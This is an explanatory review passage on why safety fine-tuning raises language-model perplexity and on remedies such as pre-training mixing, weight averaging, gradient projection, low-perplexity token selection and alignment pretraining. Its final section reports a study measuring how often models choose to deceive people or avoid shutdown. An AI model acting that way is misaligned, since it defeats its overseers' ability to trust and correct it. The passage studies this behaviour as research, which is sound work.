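Chat models also seem to encode more about the text they are about to write. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict upcoming tokens from the internal states of Llama-2-7B and its chat version. The classifiers were more accurate on the chat model for up to three tokens beyond the next one. In addition, *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) finds that falling entropy during reasoning tracks the correct answer better in instruction-tuned models than in base models of the same family.

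These are good reasons not to reject an assistant just because its perplexity has risen. The rise still matters, because an assistant needs its knowledge and a large rise is an easily measured warning to check for lost abilities.

### Where the loss matters

The loss matters most when researchers use the model's probabilities directly, for example to score how natural, surprising or original a text is. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) compared surprisal with human ratings of how novel a metaphor is. Instruction tuning weakened the relationship, except in Llama models on some datasets. A base model is usually the safer choice for this kind of work.

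Simulating writers is another case, because a program that imitates a range of novelists or survey respondents needs to reproduce unusual choices as often as people make them. A chat model that concentrates probability on a few phrasings will make these choices too rarely, even if every text it writes is good. Raising the temperature can restore some variety, but not a style to which the model now gives almost no probability.

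When a language model is used to compress text, any rise in log-loss makes the files larger, whatever its cause. On the web text, books and code that Tjuatja and Neubig used, Llama-2-7B would need about 3.3 bits per word and its chat version 3.8, so the chat version's compressed file would be 15% larger. If overconfidence caused part of the rise, the compressor could remove that part by adjusting the model's temperature and storing the setting with the file, which would take a few bytes.

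Further training may not fully restore a chat model's ability to predict text. Li and colleagues found that chat models still predicted text worse than base models after both had trained on it. A team adapting a model to predict legal or medical documents should therefore start from the base model if it can. A team building a legal assistant might still prefer the chat model, because starting from the base model would mean repeating the instruction and safety training.

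## How can the rise be limited?

The most direct way to limit the rise in perplexity is to keep training the model on ordinary text during safety training. Developers can also move the finished model's weights part of the way back to their earlier values, restrict the direction of each update, or skip the training tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. They can also add safety material to pre-training, before the model has much to forget. These methods are more general than the remedies described earlier for particular techniques, such as removing the mean direction before a weight edit or training every model on the same detoxifying text.

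All five methods have preserved general ability or reduced it only slightly, but the researchers judged them almost entirely by benchmark scores, so their effect on held-out perplexity must mostly be inferred.

| Method | Families tested | Safety training data? | Held-out perplexity measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in pre-training text | 1 (GPT-3) | Mostly helpfulness | Log-loss tracked, size of change not given |
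| Averaging old and new weights | 3 (OpenLLaMA, Mistral, Gemma) | Partly | No, benchmarks only |
| Projecting the safety gradient | 2 (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5) | Yes | No, benchmarks only |
| Training on low-perplexity tokens | 4 (Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo 2) | No | No, benchmarks only |
| Adding safety text to pre-training | 1 (custom 6.9B models) | Yes | No, benchmarks only |

### Mixing in pre-training text

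Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. To counter this, they added a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the model for predicting pre-training text:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

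Here $z$ is a piece of text from GPT-3's pre-training data. The last expectation is the model's log-loss on that text with the sign reversed, so a larger $\gamma$ penalizes a rise in that loss more heavily. The KL penalty applies only to answers the model writes, whereas the $\gamma$ term directly limits the rise in loss on ordinary text. The team set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8, and used eight pre-training examples for every answer the model wrote during training.

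The table shows results for the 175B model, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing reversed most or all of the damage on these tests. It helped much less on DROP when the prompt contained no worked examples. There, RLHF lowered the score from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing raised it only to 15.2.

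A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for mixing in pretraining data. In the 1.3B model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient $\beta$ as high as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, and penalized divergence from the original GPT-3. The scores on SQuAD and DROP still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. With mixing, a $\gamma$ of 20 or more restored both scores and reduced the reward only slightly.

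Mixing did little harm to safety as measured by toxicity. When asked to write respectfully, the 175B model had an average toxicity score of 0.205 without mixing and 0.196 with it. Mixing harmed truthfulness more, especially in the smallest model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it lowered the share of true and informative answers from 52% to 29% at 1.3B and from 75% to 69% at 175B. The models may have relearned some of those misconceptions from the pre-training text.

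The experiment also provides rare data on log-loss during RLHF. With four pre-training examples per answer instead of eight, log-loss on pre-training text often rose throughout training, despite the extra term. Ouyang and colleagues don't say by how much. More examples make the gradient estimate less noisy but take longer to process, and using eight doubled the training time. The team chose eight as a compromise between speed and log-loss. Training the 175B model this way still took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3.

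Few other developers can copy this method exactly, because most companies that release a model's weights don't release its pre-training data. A public collection of web text might work as a substitute.

### Averaging old and new weights

Averaging needs neither pre-training data nor another full training run. Lin and colleagues take the weights before RLHF, $\theta_0$, and the weights after it, $\theta$, and choose a point on the line between them:

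$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the old model and an $\alpha$ of 1 gives the new one.

The quadratic approximation described earlier suggests why this could limit a rise in perplexity. If the rise in log-loss grows with the square of the distance the weights move, keeping half the change would cut a rise of 0.4 nats to 0.1. The gain in reward should shrink more slowly, because it is roughly proportional to the distance when changes are small. Lin and colleagues didn't measure log-loss, so this prediction is untested.

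The researchers' main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Llama, and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The model generated 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best one, and the researchers trained the model on the selected answers. They repeated this for several rounds. As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and translation kept falling. Scores for common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

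Lin and colleagues compared remedies by running each one at several strengths and plotting benchmark scores against reward. A higher curve means that a remedy preserves more ability at the same reward. Averaging had a higher curve than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, LoRA, and training the model to imitate its earlier predictions. In a separate test with PPO, averaging also did better than KL penalties of three different strengths.

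Averaging scored higher on common-sense questions and translation than mixing in pre-training text did, though mixing scored higher on reading comprehension. The largest mix contained four times as much pre-training text as alignment data, but this was about 1.6 billion tokens, or only about 0.1% of OpenLLaMA's pre-training data. Lin and colleagues suggest that such a small sample covers some abilities poorly. A perplexity test might favour mixing more than these benchmarks do, because mixing trains the model to reduce log-loss on ordinary text.

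#### Different ratios for different layers

The best ratio depends on the layer. Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the other two as they were after RLHF. Averaging the lowest block improved both the reward and the benchmark scores over part of the range. Their explanation is that lower layers represent basic features of words, which are useful for every task. The old and new models may have learned somewhat different features, and combining them makes a model less likely to fail when one is misleading.

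They therefore gave each block its own ratio, $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$, and kept the mean at a chosen $\alpha$. To find the best ratios, they collected about 2,000 high-reward answers from the RLHF model and looked for the combination that made those answers most probable. This gave a better curve than a single ratio. Six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than three, probably because the extra ratios overfitted the reward.

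The method also slightly improved two finished chat models trained with DPO. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β (Mistral) | 8.10 → 9.32 | 37.5 → 38.9 | 66.3 → 66.6 | 36.6 → 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 → 11.5 | 41.2 → 42.5 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 38.1 → 38.7 |

These gains don't show how much of the alignment tax averaging removed, since the comparison leaves out the models' scores before DPO.

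Lin and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.2, which they say reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, this would keep only a fifth of RLHF's change to the weights. So small a share probably wouldn't preserve the whole benefit, so 0.2 may be the weight given to the model from before RLHF. Anyone using the method should test several values.

Their results also provide little evidence about safety, because the reward combined helpfulness with harmlessness and the win rates measured helpfulness. A study of a different remedy, gradient projection, used averaging as a baseline and measured how much averaging reduced safety.

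### Projecting the safety gradient

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (February 2026) describes a method that changes the direction of each training step. To estimate which changes to the weights would affect general ability, the researchers first calculated the gradient of the loss on two sets of examples, 200 of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. A small step $\Delta$ changes the loss on either set by approximately $g_{\text{ref}} \cdot \Delta$, where $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient for that set. A step perpendicular to $g_{\text{ref}}$ should therefore leave that loss almost unchanged.

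The method converts the reference gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and removes the part of the safety gradient $g$ that lies along them:

$$\tilde{g} = g - (g \cdot u_1)\,u_1 - (g \cdot u_2)\,u_2$$

Training then uses $\tilde{g}$ in place of $g$.

For example, a model with two weights might have one reference gradient, (3, 4), and a safety gradient of (1, −2). Dividing the reference gradient by its length, 5, gives $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. With a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary step is (−0.01, 0.02), because training moves against the safety gradient. This step lowers the safety loss by about 0.05 but raises the reference loss by 3 × (−0.01) + 4 × 0.02 = 0.05.

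The safety gradient $g$ has a component along $u$ of $g \cdot u$ = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. Projection subtracts −1 times $u$ from $g$, which gives $\tilde{g}$ = (1.6, −1.2), so the new step is (−0.016, 0.012). The reference loss changes by 3 × (−0.016) + 4 × 0.012 = 0, and the safety loss still falls by about 0.04, which is 80% of the decrease without projection.

The rule removes the component along $u$ whichever way it points, so it also discards changes that would have improved the reference loss.

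#### Results in Llama and Qwen

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models on 10,000 safety examples. As before, StrongReject measures safety and IFEval measures instruction following. SimpleQA tests short factual answers. The researchers disguised the StrongReject requests using two jailbreaking methods. "General data" means adding 10,000 ordinary chat examples to the training, not pre-training text.

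| Supervised training | Llama: StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval | Qwen: StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 1.9 | 67.3 | 44.8 | 3.3 | 64.3 |
| Safety data | 97.3 | 0.7 | 57.1 | 90.5 | 0.8 | 57.3 |
| With averaging | 77.3 | 1.4 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 2.2 | 61.7 |
| With LoRA | 96.6 | 0.4 | 51.2 | 95.5 | 0.7 | 51.4 |
| With general data | 71.4 | 3.5 | 58.6 | 70.4 | 3.5 | 53.4 |
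| With projection | 94.8 | 2.9 | 60.3 | 87.4 | 3.6 | 63.0 |

Projection reduced safety by only about 3 points in each model. It recovered about 80% of the lost instruction-following score in Qwen, but only about 30% in Llama. Plain averaging, without separate ratios for each block, recovered more of that score in Llama but lost about half the safety gain. LoRA preserved safety but made instruction following worse than full fine-tuning did, perhaps because its learning rate was a hundred times higher.

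The effect on safety varied more with DPO. In Llama, projection lowered the StrongReject score from 97.7 to 85.9 while raising the IFEval score from 41.2 to 63.8. In Qwen, it raised the StrongReject score from 63.6 to 72.6 and left IFEval almost unchanged. A developer can't assume the trade-off in one family will hold in another.

The paper's main measure is the average relative gain over ten tests. When DPO followed supervised training, projection raised this average from 34.0% to 42.7% in Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% in Llama. The separate test scores are a better guide, because relative changes exaggerate small differences on tests with very low scores. For instance, Llama's rise on SimpleQA from 1.9% to 2.9% after supervised training counts as a gain of more than 50%.

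#### What projection can protect

Two reference directions can't represent all of a model's capabilities. After DPO training, Qwen scored 1.9% on SimpleQA with only the helpfulness gradient and 3.2% with only the truthfulness gradient. Its score on AdvGLUE, a test with deliberately altered text, fell from 77.6 to about 70 with both supervised training and the projected version of it. But reference gradients from 200 school mathematics problems also protected the SimpleQA score and part of the IFEval score, so the benefit can extend beyond the subject of the reference data.

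The calculation is also accurate only for small steps. As the weights move, the reference gradients change, so the method recalculates them every 30 steps in supervised training and every 5 steps in DPO. Without these updates, Qwen's SimpleQA score after supervised training was 1.0%, barely better than with no projection. This fits the earlier point that curvature accounts for most of the damage, since a gradient measured only at the start would not capture curvature.

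Supervised training took 1 hour 49 minutes on its own, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data added.

A developer could limit a rise in perplexity by using passages of ordinary text as the reference data. Projection would then directly protect against a rise in log-loss on those passages, although the same limits would apply.

### Training on low-perplexity tokens

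Another approach is to change which tokens the model learns from. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) first run the model on each example answer. They then leave a token out of the training loss if the model gave it a probability below 0.4, which is equivalent to a perplexity (1 divided by the probability) above 2.5. This usually removes 20% to 24% of tokens.

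Surprising tokens, such as the opening words of a refusal in safety training, change the weights most. In Llama-3-8B, leaving surprising tokens out of training reduced the overall size of the weight change from 17.75 to 0.55.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on programming or mathematics problems and tested them on other tasks. The table shows the percentage change from each model's original score. The last two columns show the average change across the other tasks.

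| Model and training data | Trained task: all tokens | Low-perplexity tokens | Other tasks: all tokens | Low-perplexity tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, programming | −21.8 | 0.0 | −38.2 | +0.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, mathematics | −22.8 | +7.8 | −36.7 | −2.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, programming | −2.2 | +3.2 | −34.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | −17.8 | +6.4 | −14.1 | −0.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the models worse even at the task they were learning, which suggests its settings were poor. When Wu and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0000001, the drop in Llama's performance on other tasks after training on programming shrank from 34.7% to 1.6%. A lower learning rate therefore provides much of the apparent benefit of selecting tokens.

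Removing tokens at random also helped, reducing the loss on other tasks from 38.2% to 8.6% in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the most surprising tokens eliminated the rest of the loss, so perplexity matters but doesn't explain the whole effect.

The results also varied by model. OLMo-2-7B lost 9.1% on other tasks with ordinary training and 0.5% with token selection. Gemma-2-9B improved on other tasks with both methods, slightly more with ordinary training.

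None of the training data concerned safety. Wu and colleagues checked whether models trained on programming still refused harmful requests, and refusal rates hardly changed with or without token selection. But this shows only that the training didn't undo existing safety behaviour.

This method could make it much harder to teach a model to refuse, because a fixed threshold could remove the opening words of a refusal and leave only the predictable rest. Exempting the first few tokens of each answer might be safer.

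Alternatively, the model can write its own training answers, since it usually assigns high probability to text it generates. For programming and mathematics, Wu and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each problem and kept correct ones. This also reduced forgetting, but it took between 12 hours and more than two days of processor time, compared with minutes for selecting tokens. For safety training, a developer could use context distillation, as Meta did for Llama 2.

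### Building safety into pre-training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what its pre-training text says about AI. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. One version used this text unchanged, and another used a copy with most discussion of AI removed. In the other two, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

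The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in each of thousands of scenarios. The harmful choice might involve deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents described situations like those in one set of questions, but the researchers wrote none for a second set, which was based on textbooks.

| Pre-training text | Harmful choices, matched questions | Harmful choices, held-out questions |
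|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The difference persisted after all the models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which included safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged text. The test used simple two-way choices and didn't cover toxic language or refusals.

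The average score on seven ability tests, measured after post-training, fell from 49% to 45%. The losses were larger on two reasoning tests, from 85% to 74% on ARC Easy and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, while instruction following stayed the same. Adding the synthetic documents only near the end of pre-training reduced the average loss to about 2 points, but with this approach accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 53% to 47%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced processor and Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat them.

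In principle, the synthetic documents should barely affect perplexity on web text. If a perfectly flexible model assigned a 1% probability to each document being synthetic, its loss on a whole web document would rise by only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Pre-training also continues to penalise any drop in accuracy on web text, whereas ordinary safety fine-tuning doesn't. Filtering may raise perplexity more. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which removing documents linked to harmful phrases made models less harmful but slightly worse at language modelling.

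Adding safety text to pre-training could reduce the rise in perplexity if developers then needed less safety fine-tuning, or a gentler form of it, to reach the same level of safety. Later training would still cause some rise. To test this, researchers could give increasing amounts of safety fine-tuning to base models pre-trained with and without safety text, then compare their held-out perplexity once they are equally safe.
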